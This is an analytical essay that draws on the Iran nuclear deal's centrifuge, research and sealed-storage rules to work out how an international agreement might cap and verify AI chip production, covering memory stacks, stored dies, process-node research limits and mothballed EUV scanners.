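Memory deliveries would provide an independent check on reported chip output. An H100 uses five working stacks of high-bandwidth memory, so making 360,000 a month takes 1.8 million stacks. If memory makers delivered 1.9 million, inspectors would ask about the other 100,000, which would be enough for 20,000 chips. Some would have failed during assembly, and the packaging plant would have to show inspectors the failed stacks. The memory comes from different companies than the processors, and often from a different country, so hiding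 chips would require falsifying both sets of records.

A cap on the number of stacks would need frequent revision. Nvidia's newer B200 uses eight stacks, so 1.8 million stacks would supply only 225,000 B200s, but each chip is much more powerful. Newer stacks also hold more data. A cap on total memory capacity and speed would last longer, although some AI chips don't use high-bandwidth memory and instead keep their data in memory built into the processor.

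Dividing a memory cap among companies would be difficult too, because their market shares change quickly and fixed quotas would soon be out of date. Limiting the total and letting companies trade allowances would be simpler. Inspectors would still need to know each plant's capacity, in stacks a month for memory and wafers a month for packaging, because a plant running below its limit could speed up after a breach.

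### Which chips to exempt

Phone and car chips are the obvious candidates for an exemption like the one for reactor fuel. The JCPOA's test was whether someone could readily turn the fuel back into UF6. A similar test for chips would be whether someone could readily use them in a large AI system.

A phone processor should usually qualify for an exemption because its memory is slow compared with an AI chip's and it lacks the fast connections needed to work with thousands of others. Some car chips would be harder to classify because self-driving systems need powerful AI processors. The agreement could exempt these chips only after the manufacturer had built them into the car's computer, just as Iran's exemption could cover fabricated fuel but not loose oxide. Inspectors would still need to check how easily someone could remove the chips.

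Manufacturers could also limit what an AI chip can do, much as impurities make reactor fuel harder to convert. Scher and Thiergart propose connecting a group of, say, 128 chips with fast links but giving the group only a slow link to the outside. The group could then run a trained language model efficiently but could not contribute much to a large training run. They think this would need only minor changes to existing technology, along with physical access and monitoring. A government breaking the agreement might restore faster outside links, so the exemption should depend on how long that would take.

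### Stored processors and chips already in use

A company could prepare for a breach by stockpiling dies, which are individual chips cut from a wafer but not yet packaged. If the example fab set aside a tenth of its good processors for two years, it would have 864,000 dies. It could then reach a target of 1 million in 12 days of production instead of 2.8 months, if it had enough memory and packaging. Counting current wafer starts and finished AI chips would not reveal the stockpile.

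An inventory cap should therefore include every working processor from the moment it passes its tests, packaged or not. Companies have legitimate reasons to keep some dies, such as a temporary shortage of memory. Following the plan for Iran's part-made fuel plates, they could store surplus dies abroad under seal and get them back when a monitored data centre had room. Inspectors could release the dies in small lots, as paragraph 60 provided for research-reactor fuel, and check where each lot went before releasing the next.

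Chips already in use would need an initial inventory. Scher and Thiergart suggest that owners declare their chips and that inspectors visit the data centres, count the chips and install cameras to make sure none are removed. Exempting small data centres would be risky, because sites with about 5,000 chips each could be used together for a large training run. Finding the sites would take far more work than identifying the owners. Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI traced most of the world's frontier AI chips to their owners but identified the buildings housing only 15 percent of them, or about 3 million. Epoch AI was looking only for large sites, so a comprehensive search should find more.

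If an agreement required countries to reduce their chip stocks, the owners would expect compensation. Iran received natural uranium in exchange for the enriched uranium it shipped to Russia, but there is no similarly cheap raw material to exchange for AI chips. An H100 cost about $31,000 in 2025, so buying back 1 million chips at that price would cost about $31 billion. Leaving them in monitored data centres would be much cheaper, but the host government could still seize them.

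## Limits on centrifuge research, and on developing the next process node

A cap on the number of machines limits output less as the machines improve. Iranian officials claimed 10 SWU a year for the IR-6 centrifuge, and at that rate about 455 of them could have replaced all 5,060 IR-1s at Natanz. The JCPOA therefore limited centrifuge research as well, but did not ban it outright, because its preface described a gradual move to a commercial enrichment programme in Iran.

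### What Iran could test

Annex I of the *Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action* set a separate limit for each model. These limits were to last ten years:

| Model | Tests with uranium |
|---|---|
| IR-2m, IR-6s, IR-7 | None |
| IR-4 | One single machine and one cascade of up to 10 |
| IR-5 | One single machine |
| IR-6, IR-8 | Single machines and "intermediate cascades", then up to 30 machines of each model from year eight and a half |

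Iran could also run mechanical tests on up to two single machines of each of these seven models. A mechanical test spins the centrifuge without uranium to see whether the rotor and bearings survive. Measuring how well the machine separates isotopes requires uranium, and finding out whether many machines work well together requires a cascade. Iran had to go from single machines to small cascades and then to larger ones "in a logical sequence". The 30-machine stage would have begun in July 2024, whereas a production cascade has more than 160 machines.

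For 15 years, Iran could test centrifuges with uranium only at the pilot plant at Natanz. It had to adapt the pipework there to suit small groups of machines, and remove two 164-machine cascades, one of IR-2ms and one of IR-4s. But it could keep testing both cascades until the deal took effect, "in order to complete the necessary tests", so its engineers had the results before Iran dismantled the cascades.

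Iran's centrifuge research was not supposed to add to its uranium stockpile. For the IR-6 and IR-8 cascades, paragraph 39 required Iran to recombine the enriched and depleted streams through welded pipes, in a way that made it impossible to draw off either one. The IAEA checked the arrangement. If a small cascade split 10 kilograms of natural uranium into 4 kilograms at 0.9 percent U-235 and 6 kilograms at 0.585 percent, recombining them would give 10 kilograms at 0.711 percent, the same as at the start. The engineers could still learn how well the machines worked, but they couldn't keep the enriched uranium.

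Paragraph 43 let Iran keep designing new centrifuges on computers, including at universities. Iran had to present a project to the Joint Commission and get its approval before building a prototype for mechanical testing. Inspectors would have struggled to monitor every computer simulation, so it made sense to control the first step that required hardware.

From the end of year eight, paragraph 63 allowed Iran to make up to 200 IR-6s and 200 IR-8s a year, but without rotors until year ten. The Bipartisan Policy Center's *Iran Deal*, a critical 2015 reading, objected that this would give Iran a "surge capacity" as soon as the deal's initial period ended. The objection is reasonable, because after two years Iran could have had 400 incomplete machines of each model. If they achieved only half the output Iranian officials claimed (10 SWU for the IR-6 and at least 20 for the IR-8), they would have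 added 6,000 SWU a year once fitted with rotors. Together with the IR-1s, they would have cut the breakout time from 11.6 months to about five.

Iran would first have had to make 800 sets of rotors, the most demanding part of the machine, while inspectors were counting its rotor tubes. The rule therefore added some delay, but probably less than a ban on making the machines would have. Iran's confidential plan for deploying the machines was a separate problem.

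### How many is "roughly 10"?

The main disputes over research concerned the IR-6 centrifuge, because the deal did not specify how many machines made up an intermediate cascade. Iran had promised the IAEA in its long-term plan that it would operate "roughly 10". When reports suggested that it was running as many as 13, some parties thought the limit should be 11, while others thought "roughly" might cover 13, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2017). The United States, Britain, France and Germany reportedly settled on 11. Iran did not accept that reading but complied with it.

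At the claimed output, three extra IR-6s would add 30 SWU a year, less than one percent of the permitted capacity at Natanz. The Carnegie Endowment also doubted that 13 machines would have sped up Iran's research much. But the negotiators could have avoided the dispute by writing a number into the deal.

A larger dispute began in May 2019, a year after the United States left the deal. The IAEA reported that Iran had installed up to 33 IR-6s and was testing 10 of them with uranium. The agency had previously reported that Iran's research stayed "within the limits defined in the JCPOA", but this time it stated only that Iran had used centrifuges "specified in the JCPOA", according to *Iran’s centrifuge use questioned by UN atomic watchdog*, an Associated Press story in the Las Vegas Review-Journal. A diplomat said that the uranium feed line to the new machines was under IAEA seal.

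The United States called this a clear violation, but European diplomats, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Accuses Iran Prematurely of Violating Nuclear Deal*, called it a "gray area". A leaked copy of Iran's research plan suggested that Iran could go from about 10 IR-6 centrifuges to 20 around April 2020, but neither the plan nor the deal appeared to state when Iran could install machines it was not yet using. The Arms Control Association thought Iran might be exploiting that gap.

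A chip agreement could easily leave the same gap. If it allowed a pilot line 500 test wafers a month, a company might install enough equipment for 5,000 and argue that it was using only a tenth of that capacity. The agreement would have to limit both the wafers and the equipment.

### What Iran learned after 2019

In September 2019, President Hassan Rouhani announced that Iran would drop all its research commitments. Two days later, Iran told the IAEA that it would install more advanced centrifuges at the pilot plant (IAEA 2019).

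*Beyond the IR-1* (Voûte and Lincy, 2021) reports that Iran was testing a cascade of 72 IR-6s by early 2020 and 135 machines by June. In April 2021 it began using IR-4s and IR-6s to enrich uranium to 60 percent. Iran had gone from 10-machine tests of the IR-6 to production in about 19 months. Under the deal, it would still have been three years away from testing 30 at once. The research limits had evidently slowed Iran's work without setting it back far.

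By August 2021 Iran was enriching uranium with about 870 IR-2ms, 501 IR-4s and 164 IR-6s. Voûte and Lincy cite estimates of 3 to 4 SWU a year for each IR-2m and IR-4, while The Iran Primer's *Iran's Centrifuges* gives 4 to 5. If the IR-6 achieved between half and all of its claimed output, the 1,535 machines together supplied 4,900 to 8,500 SWU a year. Even the low figure is more than the 5,060 IR-1s could supply.

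*Restoring the JCPOA's Nuclear Limits* (Arms Control Association, 2022) notes that Iran also developed centrifuge designs the deal did not cover. One was the IR-9, which is more than five metres tall. Iranian officials claimed it could produce 40 to 50 SWU a year, but in February 2021 Iran was testing only one IR-9 with uranium.

It is harder to tell how much Iran had learned while it was still keeping to the limits. In January 2019 David Albright of the Institute for Science and International Security said that nearly all of Iran's advanced centrifuges were failing. The next month Ali Akbar Salehi, the head of Iran's atomic energy organisation, said that Iran had finished testing the IR-2m and IR-4, had all the data and could easily make them on an industrial scale. Jewish Virtual Library's *Iran Continues to Advance Nuclear Program* records both claims. Salehi had a reason to boast, but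 later events supported his claim that the machines worked. Those events are weaker evidence that Iran could mass-produce them, because it already had about 1,000 IR-2ms in storage from before the deal.

More powerful centrifuges also make a secret plant easier to hide, because it needs fewer of them. Enriching enough natural uranium for one bomb in a year takes about 5,360 SWU, the annual output of about 5,950 IR-1s. At the claimed outputs, 536 IR-6s or fewer than 140 IR-9s would be enough.

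Rafael Grossi, the head of the IAEA, argued in 2021 that nobody could undo the knowledge Iran had gained from its research. He told the Financial Times that most of Iran's steps since 2018 were reversible but that its research was an "issue" (JNS). He also said that a "linear return to 2015 is no longer possible", and that the remaining option was to keep Iran's activities below the 2015 limits and verify them (Crisis Group). After Israel and the United States bombed Iran's nuclear sites in June 2025, he said Iran could have a few cascades running again within months (*Iran Could Resume Uranium Enrichment Within Months, Says UN Nuclear Chief*). He repeated the point about military action in March 2026 (IANS, 2026). Western governments also described Iran's gain in knowledge as irreversible (Daily Sabah, *Iran can't 'disinvent' nuclear tech, may soon resume enrichment*).

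Iran could ship its uranium abroad a second time and put its centrifuges back into storage, but it could not hand back test results. If a research limit breaks down, restoring it only prevents further learning, so the other limits have to become stricter to give the same warning. The importance of this knowledge can be overstated, though. A country that knows how to build an IR-6 still needs carbon fibre, machine tools and experienced technicians to build thousands of them, and skills fade when teams break up.

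### How chipmakers develop a node

Developing a new process node takes years and involves four overlapping stages. Engineers begin with computer models of the transistors and wiring they hope to make. They then process test wafers, many of which go through only part of the production line to test a single step, such as a new etch. These wafers carry simple test structures whose electrical properties show whether the step worked.

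Next, a pilot line runs the whole process. The first complete circuits are usually blocks of memory, because they repeat the same small pattern many times, which makes faults easy to locate. Chip designers receive rules describing what the process can make, and begin adapting their products. In the last stage, yield learning, engineers trace defects in volume production to particular machines and adjust them.

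A simple formula shows how much that last stage matters:

yield = e^(−area × defects per unit of area)

An H100-sized processor covers about 8 square centimetres. With 0.2 fatal defects per square centimetre, as a process might have early on, the yield is 20 percent, or 12 good processors per wafer. With 0.064 defects per square centimetre, the yield is 60 percent, the figure assumed for the example fab. If engineers then halve the defects, the yield rises to 77 percent, and the fab makes 29 percent more good processors from the same number of wafers.

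TSMC began volume production at 2 nanometres in late 2025. Earlier that year it had announced a successor for 2028, called A14, which it expected to fit over 20 percent more logic into the same area. Intel said it planned to use High NA scanners for its own next process, 14A. Chipmakers work on several nodes at once, so a freeze at 2 nanometres now would interrupt work on later nodes. Their engineers would keep what they had learned, much as Iran kept its data on the IR-4.

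### A chip version of the research rules

Each of the JCPOA's research rules has a plausible counterpart:

| Rule for Iran | Counterpart for chips |
|---|---|
| Uranium tests on four named models | AI chips only on listed process nodes |
| A maximum number of machines per test | A maximum number of test wafers a month |
| Enriched and depleted uranium remixed | Test wafers destroyed after measurement |
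| Uranium tests at one pilot plant | One pilot line per company |
| Computer modelling allowed, prototypes only with approval | Simulation allowed, but approval needed before first silicon (the first wafers of a new process or chip design) |
| New machines built without rotors | New scanners delivered without light sources |

The rule limiting production to a list of permitted nodes would be the easiest to check. Names such as "3-nanometre" are too loose, so an agreement would have to define a node by its transistor type and the smallest spacing between its transistors and wires. Inspectors could buy a finished chip, cut it open and examine both under an electron microscope. Commercial analysts already do this, which is how TechInsights identified SMIC's 7-nanometre process.

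Destroying the output would matter more for chips than for uranium. Ten IR-6s at their claimed output would need over 50 years to do the enrichment work for one bomb. A pilot line running 500 wafers a month could make 6,000 large processors a month even at a 20 percent yield, and reach 100,000 in under 17 months. A company would want to keep some of them for customer samples and for reliability tests, which can take months, and inspectors could allow a small number under seal. For the rest, the nearest equivalent to welding the pipes together would be to require masks that print only test structures and memory blocks, so that no wafer ever held a complete AI processor.

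A limit on test wafers would slow learning without stopping it. If each experiment uses one carrier of 25 wafers, a limit of 500 wafers a month allows 20 experiments a month, or 240 a year. Halving the limit would halve the number of experiments, but engineers would drop the least useful ones first and simulate more, so development would take less than twice as long.

The JCPOA's single test site was reasonable for one country with one enrichment programme. For chips, one pilot line per company is more realistic, because a single line for the world would force TSMC, Samsung and Intel to develop their most valuable secrets in the same building. Companies do share research centres, notably imec in Belgium, but they use them mainly for early work and develop the finished process in their own facilities.

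High NA scanners would have been good candidates for restriction to pilot lines a few years ago, when only a handful existed. Intel has since approved them for some production, so confining them to research would now mean removing working machines from a factory, which would be harder to negotiate than keeping them out would have been.

Approval before first silicon should work well for AI chips, because only a limited number of companies design them and each design needs its own expensive masks. The scanner rule has the same weakness as letting Iran build centrifuges without rotors. A company could have the building, tools and staff ready, so a government breaking the agreement would need only the light sources.

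### Research on the production line

Iran did its centrifuge research in a separate plant, on different machines from the ones it used for production. A chip fab does much of its research on the production line. To find out whether a longer etch reduces defects, engineers might etch half the wafers in a carrier for the usual time and half for longer, then sell the working chips from both halves.

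If 5 percent of the example fab's 10,000 monthly wafers carry an experiment of this kind, that is 500 wafers, as many as the pilot line has. Some of the results would also help with the next node, since a cleaner etch or a better-aligned layer is useful at any size. Inspectors could not easily tell from a changed setting whether the engineers were trying to improve the current node or develop the next one.

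Banning such changes would be impractical. Machines drift, parts wear out and suppliers change their chemicals, so a fab that never adjusted anything would soon see its yield fall. An agreement could instead allow any change that did not alter the node's measured dimensions. Fabs already keep detailed records of process changes, and inspectors could check them for attempts to shrink the pattern. But yield would continue to improve under this rule. On the figures above, the example fab would gain more processors by halving its defects than from the 20 percent increase in density expected from A14. The parties would have to lower the wafer cap as yields rose, or accept a higher output.

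Because of these difficulties, an agreement would probably work better if it mainly restricted the use of a new node and treated limits on research as a supplement. A company might secretly develop much of a 1.4-nanometre process, but if it sold millions of chips made with that process, someone would measure one and discover the violation. A government that planned to break the agreement could use the chips itself without selling them, so preventing this would depend mainly on the limits on scanners and pilot-line equipment.

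### Faster chips on the same node

Companies can also improve AI chips without a new node. Nvidia's H100 and B200 both use versions of TSMC's 5-nanometre process. According to Nvidia's specifications, the B200 does about 2.3 times as many 16-bit calculations a second as the H100 and has about 2.4 times the memory bandwidth.

Most of the first gain came from packaging. The B200 joins two large dies where the H100 has one, so the gain per die was only about 14 percent. Unlike a cap on the number of chips, a cap on wafer starts would account for this, because a chip with two dies uses twice the silicon.

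Lower precision is harder to deal with. The B200 can calculate with 4-bit numbers, which the H100 cannot, and this doubles its speed again for AI models that can tolerate less precise arithmetic. The memory gain came from separate factories with their own development programmes. A freeze on processor nodes would not restrict any of these improvements, and companies would invest more in them if they could no longer shrink their transistors.

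The Iran deal had less of this problem because enrichment has only one relevant output, which separative work units (SWU) measure for any centrifuge design. For chips, the parties would need to agree on a measure of computing power per wafer that covered precision and memory, and update it with each generation.

### Article VIII of the MIRI draft

Scher and colleagues propose broader limits. Article VIII of their draft restricts four kinds of research, two of them on AI software. The other two are "advancements in the fabrication of AI-relevant chips or chip components" and the design of faster or more efficient AI chips. A Research Controls division would classify each activity as either prohibited or controlled, with "controlled" meaning that governments must monitor it. Countries could not fund, teach, publish or otherwise assist prohibited research. Article VIII of the draft treaty in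 *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* has nearly the same list, with the stronger category called "Banned".

They worry more about losing the ability to monitor than about a sudden jump in permitted output, which was the concern behind the JCPOA's research rules. A simpler way to make chips could allow production outside the few plants that inspectors can watch. More efficient chips would also use less electricity for the same work, which would make a secret data centre easier to hide. Covering chip design closes off a way to improve chips that a node freeze leaves open.

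The draft is much less specific than Annex I. It lists no permitted nodes, sets no number of test wafers and designates no site. Read literally, "advancements in the fabrication" could include an engineer's routine work to reduce defects. The division could classify that work as controlled and let it continue, but it would then have to monitor most of what process engineers do. The draft's flexibility is useful in a fast-moving industry, but it also invites a much larger dispute than the one over "roughly 10".

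Under Article IX, governments could check compliance by interviewing researchers, tracking where they work and placing auditors in high-risk organisations. Scher and colleagues estimate that the main AI hardware companies employ around a million people, of whom perhaps only a few thousand are crucial researchers. They suggest that monitoring the companies would be cheaper than monitoring individuals, because a small group could not build its own advanced fab. This argument is convincing for a new production process but less so for chip design, which a modest team can do on ordinary computers, although the team would still need a fab to make the chip.

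The precedents cited include American laws that restrict nuclear information and let the government keep patents secret, and a centre set up in 1994 that kept former Soviet weapons scientists in civilian work. Process engineers affected by a freeze could often move to older nodes, where their skills would still be useful. Paying them to stay there might cost less than dealing with the consequences if another government hired them.

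### An older argument about Moore's law

Gwern Branwen, a pseudonymous American essayist, proposed slowing chip development more than a decade ago in *Slowing Moore's Law*. Moore's law is the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. Gwern was concerned with brain emulation, or running a copy of a human mind on a computer, which would need enormous computing power. He argued that this power depended on ever more advanced chip fabs, and that fabs were so expensive and vulnerable to governments that international regulation could delay brain emulation.

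In a discussion of the idea, he claimed that stopping Moore's law would be easier than stopping the spread of nuclear weapons. He reasoned that a country defying a chip freeze would have to go beyond the best existing technology without foreign suppliers, while one that wants a bomb only has to repeat what others did decades ago. He added that no rogue state had ever built a hydrogen bomb, which may no longer be true, since North Korea claimed to have tested one in 2017.

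A freeze at the frontier would be easier to hold than a limit on a country that is behind, provided every leading company observed it, because TSMC has nobody to copy for its next node. Iran was catching up, and it knew that better machines were possible because others had built them. Its first centrifuges came from European designs of the 1970s that the Pakistani metallurgist A.Q. Khan had stolen, according to Voûte and Lincy.

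A critic replied that the obstacle was political. The Non-Proliferation Treaty let the five recognised nuclear powers keep their weapons, so they had a strong interest in enforcing it, and some of their allies gained protection without paying for programmes of their own. A chip freeze would immediately harm every country that joined, including those that only buy computers. The critic expected that the leading manufacturers would never agree, and that China would carry on even if they did.

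Gwern answered that chips are small and easily traded, so a country with fabs keeps little of the benefit, and that China would need decades to catch up without foreign help. The first point is much less convincing now that governments subsidise domestic fabs and restrict chip exports, believing that the advantage is large. The second has held up better, but only in part. SMIC reached 7 nanometres without EUV scanners, using DUV machines bought abroad, while TSMC has moved on to 2 nanometres. If TSMC stopped there, Chinese engineers would have a fixed target, and a freeze that excluded China would steadily reduce the lead of the countries that kept to it.

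## Sealed storage of removed centrifuges, and mothballed lithography tools

Iran kept most of its centrifuges as well as its engineers' knowledge. The JCPOA did not require it to destroy the roughly 13,000 centrifuges it removed. Iran stored them in Hall B, a production hall at the same Natanz plant where the permitted 5,060 continued enriching uranium. Negotiators of a chip agreement would also have to choose between storing surplus lithography scanners and destroying them.

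### What went into Hall B

Paragraph 29 of Annex I of the *Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action* required Iran to remove the excess centrifuges along with the pipes that carried uranium gas through their cascades, the pipes' valves and pressure gauges, and the frequency inverters, which supply the electricity that sets a centrifuge's speed. If the pipes and inverters had stayed in place, Iran could have refilled the empty cascades quickly. Paragraphs 47 and 48 applied similar rules to Fordow, where Iran stripped one wing completely, down to the cabling and the blocks the centrifuges stood on, and took two cascades out of the other. All of this equipment went to Hall B too.

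Under paragraph 70, the IAEA could use measures such as seals and cameras to monitor the store continuously for 15 years, five years longer than the cap on centrifuges lasted. It was to check that machines left Hall B only to replace broken ones.

Iran removed the centrifuges quickly. It took 4,112 IR-1s out of the main hall at Natanz in the first four weeks, about 147 a day, according to World Nuclear News' *Iran removes centrifuges from enrichment plants*. It removed the more powerful IR-2ms at only six a day. The Arms Control Association's *Iran Dismantling Centrifuges, IAEA Says* notes that none of these machines had been enriching uranium, so Iran began with the ones it needed least. It finished at Natanz within 90 days. Fordow took another year, and the IAEA (2017) confirmed that Iran met the deadline.

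### What Iran had to disable

The negotiators insisted on lasting damage in two places, one of which was the Arak reactor. Iran had to remove the calandria, the vessel at the reactor's core, and fill its openings with concrete. The IAEA confirmed in January 2016 that nobody could use the vessel again. Iran kept it, and the other parties promised to help build a redesigned reactor.

Iran also disabled one test cascade at the Natanz pilot plant. Under paragraph 41, it took out the rotors, removed the electrical systems and injected epoxy resin into the pipes. To use the cascade again, Iran would have had to replace the pipework as well as the rotors.

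The epoxied cascade consisted of IR-1s, Iran's weakest centrifuges. About 1,000 IR-2ms from the main plant went into Hall B intact, along with 164 IR-2ms and 164 IR-4s from the pilot plant. Disabling the better machines and storing the weaker ones would have made more sense if the aim was to lengthen the breakout time.

### How fast the machines could return

In July 2016 Salehi, Iran's atomic energy chief, said that Iran could restore its old enrichment capacity within 45 days. Heinonen, the former IAEA inspector, thought this plausible in FDD's *Iran's Breakout Time Drops Below Administration Benchmarks*, because the centrifuges were intact and the pipes and electronics were stored with them. (FDD is the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington think tank critical of the deal.)

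Brookings' *Iranian breakout timelines in a comprehensive deal*, a mid-2015 defence of the coming agreement, predicted that reinstallation would be much slower. Workers have to install, balance and spin up each centrifuge, and careless work can wreck it. Iran expanded fastest in the two years to November 2013, installing about 5,000 centrifuges in the first year and about 6,000 in the second. But a shortage of machines may have slowed Iran in those years, and it would not have had that shortage with a full store next door.

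The pace of reinstallation makes a large difference to breakout time. Misztal and Ruhe (2022), in *Iran's Short Breakout Time Under JCPOA 2.0*, estimate that an IR-2m does 4.1 times as much work as an IR-1, or about 3.7 SWU a year if an IR-1 does 0.9. At those rates, the 12,000 IR-1s and 1,000 IR-2ms removed from the two production plants could supply about 14,500 SWU a year, more than three times the permitted capacity. The next table shows how reinstalling them would change the breakout time of 11.6 months, assuming Iran reinstalled the IR-2ms first and every machine worked. The second pace in the table comes from a blog post, *Coming Up Short*, which reports that Iran more recently installed close to six cascades a month.

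| Pace of reinstallation | Time to reinstall all 13,000 | Breakout time |
|---|---|---|
| No reinstallation | – | 11.6 months |
| 500 a month (Iran's fastest year before the deal) | 26 months | 6.3 months |
| 1,000 a month (about six cascades) | 13 months | 5.5 months |
| 4,650 a month (the pace of removal in 2015) | 2.8 months | 3.6 months |
| 8,800 a month (Salehi's claim) | 1.5 months | 3.2 months |

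The Irish Times' *How long would it take Iran to build a nuclear bomb?* similarly warned in 2018 that the time could fall to about three months if Iran reassembled its centrifuges. Even the slowest pace of reassembly would nearly halve the official estimate of one year. That estimate therefore depended on other governments stopping Iran soon after it began taking centrifuges out of storage. Brookings argued that they would have the chance, because inspectors would be very unlikely to miss 13,000 centrifuges being moved. This is a convincing argument about detection, but it barely addresses how quickly governments would respond.

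### Why not destroy them?

Critics of the deal wanted Iran to destroy its spare centrifuges. Brookings called this the worst thing the negotiators could do. Without spares, Iran would have demanded a factory to replace the IR-1s that broke down, and a busy legal factory would have made it harder to spot parts going to a secret plant.

This is a good argument for keeping the IR-1s. It doesn't apply to the IR-2ms, because the deal didn't allow Iran to enrich uranium with them, so it needed no spares. At 500 machines a month, destroying the IR-2ms would have added about two months to the breakout time, and destroying all 12,000 IR-1s only half a month. At the pace Iran removed them, destroying the IR-1s would have added nearly three months, and destroying the IR-2ms less than one. The deal could have stored the IR-1s and required Iran to destroy the IR-2ms or send them abroad, though Iran might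 have refused.

### Out of storage after 2019

Iran took its more advanced centrifuges back out of storage in 2019. On 8 September it told the IAEA that it would reinstall the pipes for the two 164-machine cascades at the pilot plant, and inspectors saw preparations that day. On 25 September the IAEA found that Iran was still installing the pipes but had begun to reinstall the centrifuges. By November Iran was collecting enriched uranium from both cascades, according to FDD's *IAEA Iran Safeguards Report Analysis* (2019). FDD estimated that Iran's total enrichment capacity had risen by 36 percent, from 4,550 to 6,200 SWU a year.

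Iran thus took about two months to bring back 328 machines, slower than any pace in the table. But it was working on only two lines and had no need to hurry. A government racing for a bomb would use more crews.

Murphy reported for Reuters that on 21 April 2021 inspectors found up to 1,044 IR-2ms and 348 IR-4s installed at the main underground plant, but he did not say where they came from. Most of the IR-2ms probably came from Hall B, since Iran had put about 1,160 of them into storage. It had stored only 164 IR-4s, so it must have built the others.

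Iran left most of the removed IR-1s in storage because it had better machines to install. By Misztal and Ruhe's count, it had 6,272 installed IR-1s in February 2022, only 168 more than the deal allowed. Voûte and Lincy doubted that breakdowns and sabotage had greatly reduced Iran's total stock of IR-1s, so it probably still had more than 10,000 in reserve.

By then diplomats were trying to revive the deal, and the same storage rule would have been much more generous to Iran. Misztal and Ruhe of JINSA, a Washington group that opposed returning to the deal, calculated that Iran would store 3,068 centrifuges with the capacity of about 9,200 IR-1s. They allowed three weeks to reinstall them, about the pace at which Iran had removed IR-1s in 2015, and put the breakout time at 6.5 months (their steps add up to 26 weeks, or six calendar months). They wanted Iran to destroy its advanced centrifuges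 or ship them out. The Institute for Science and International Security also preferred destroying them to mothballing them, according to JNS's *Report Iran accelerated its deployment of advanced centrifuges*.

Sealed storage is also useful only while inspectors can monitor it. The IAEA verified the deal's limits on the agreed terms only until 23 February 2021 (IAEA 2021), about a third of the way through the 15 years set in paragraph 70. American and Israeli strikes in June 2025 left the underground halls at Natanz "extensively damaged", according to Iran International, and may have destroyed much of what was still in Hall B. The Institute for Science and International Security's *Comprehensive Updated Assessment of Iranian Nuclear Sites* noted that in November 2025 nobody outside Iran knew how many centrifuges it had built but never installed.

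### Taking a scanner out of use

Storing an EUV scanner takes much more work than storing a centrifuge. The scanner produces light by firing a laser at droplets of molten tin, and extremely smooth mirrors direct that light through a vacuum. To mothball the machine, engineers would have to shut down the laser, clear out the tin, drain the cooling water and disconnect the hydrogen supply. They would also have to protect the mirrors from moisture and dirt, since even a thin film of contamination can spoil them.

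A scanner that stays in place needs only seals, cameras and a meter on its power supply, although someone would have to open the seals for maintenance. To move it, engineers have to take it apart and pack the modules in clean containers. An ordinary EUV scanner fills about 40 freight containers. The new site needs a floor that barely vibrates and new connections for power, gas and water. Engineers then align the optics, print test wafers and adjust the scanner until its patterns line up with those of the fab's other machines.

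Published times for these steps are scarce. The best-documented case is a new machine, ASML's first High NA scanner, which was shipped to Intel's site in Oregon in about 250 crates, starting in December 2023. Intel announced in April 2024 that it had assembled the scanner and was starting to calibrate it. ASML expected such an installation to take 250 engineers about six months. A smaller, familiar model should be faster, but a crated scanner would probably still take months to return to production.

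Restarting equipment in place takes less time. Samsung's fab in Austin, Texas, took roughly six weeks to return to near-normal output after a winter storm cut off its power in February 2021. That fab made older chips without EUV, and the shutdown was sudden, so its recovery is only a rough guide to how long a carefully mothballed scanner would take to restart.

### Degrees of disablement

Suppose the example fab owns four NXE:3800E scanners. One is enough for its permitted 10,000 wafer starts a month, and the agreement takes the other three out of use. If the government breaks the agreement, the fab keeps making 360,000 AI processors a month while engineers bring back the other scanners. Output then rises to 1.44 million a month once the first extra wafers have spent four months on the line.

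For a target of 2 million processors, the stored scanners hardly matter. The fab reaches that number in 5.6 months with one scanner, and the other three help only if they are running within about seven weeks. They matter much more for a target of 5 million:

| What happens to the three scanners | Assumed time to restart | Breakout time for 5 million processors |
|---|---|---|
| Idle but ready to run | None | 6.5 months |
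| Powered down and sealed in place | 1.5 months | 7.6 months |
| Light sources and optics stored elsewhere in the country | 3 months | 8.7 months |
| Whole machines crated and stored in the country | 6 months | 11.0 months |
| Key modules or whole machines held abroad | No return | 13.9 months |
| Destroyed | No replacement | 13.9 months |

The restart times are assumptions based loosely on the Austin and High NA cases, and the fab could save some weeks by starting extra wafers before the scanners were ready. The fab would also need enough other tools, memory and packaging for the higher output. Still, the results suggest that where the parts are stored matters more than how thoroughly engineers dismantle the machine. Sealing a scanner and leaving it in the fab adds about a month. Sending its light source to a country that will not return it adds more than seven months, as much as destroying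 the whole machine. By this standard, Iran's centrifuges were badly placed, because they were stored in Hall B, part of the plant they had come from.

Brookings' objection to destruction is also weaker for scanners. Iran would have needed a domestic factory to replace destroyed centrifuges, but a fab that loses its spare scanners can buy replacements from ASML, and inspectors could count ASML's output. The objection would apply again if a country learned to make its own scanners.

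Owners would still resist destruction. Three NXE:3800Es cost about $540 million, and a company that agreed to scrap them would be betting that the agreement would last. Governments might resist too, because a world that had scrapped its scanners would need years to rebuild them. Barnett and colleagues list reversibility "once safety is assured" as a consideration in designing an AI halt. Storing the scanners abroad would preserve the option of restarting production and give nearly the same protection as destruction, provided that the host country is reliable. The owner would keep its property, but the machines would lose value every year as ASML brought out faster models. Some compensation, perhaps a yearly rent, would probably be necessary.

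Storing only the light sources and optics abroad would be cheaper than moving whole scanners. Scher and colleagues suggest holding key equipment in third countries for similar reasons. The main risk is that a government might secretly obtain a second set of parts, so inspectors would still have to monitor the scanners left in the country.

### Switching scanners off from a distance

Bloomberg reported in May 2024 that ASML and TSMC had ways to disable EUV scanners remotely if China invaded Taiwan. Its unnamed sources said ASML had reassured Dutch officials about this. The report did not establish how the mechanism works, how long a machine would stay disabled or whether anyone had tested it on a working fab.

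Mark Liu, then TSMC's chairman, had made a different claim in a 2022 CNN interview. He said an invader could not operate TSMC's fabs because they depend on a constant connection with foreign suppliers for everything from materials to software. Liu's claim is easier to believe because it requires no secret switch. But a scanner that lost support would stop gradually, as parts wore out and faults built up, and a fab with a stock of spares might run for months.

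A remote switch has a large advantage over storage because it could also stop scanners that the agreement allows to keep working. But a government planning a breach can cut the machine's network connection first. ASML could design scanners to stop unless they received a fresh authorisation every week, so that cutting the connection would shut them down. Chipmakers would object that a network fault or a hacker could then halt a fab worth tens of billions of dollars. Skilled engineers with physical access to the machine might also eventually get past a software lock.

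Other governments would have to trust whoever controlled the switch. China would have little reason to accept one controlled by a Dutch company under American pressure, and TSMC's customers would worry about any switch that China could use. Removing the light source is a cruder safeguard, but inspectors from any country can verify it.

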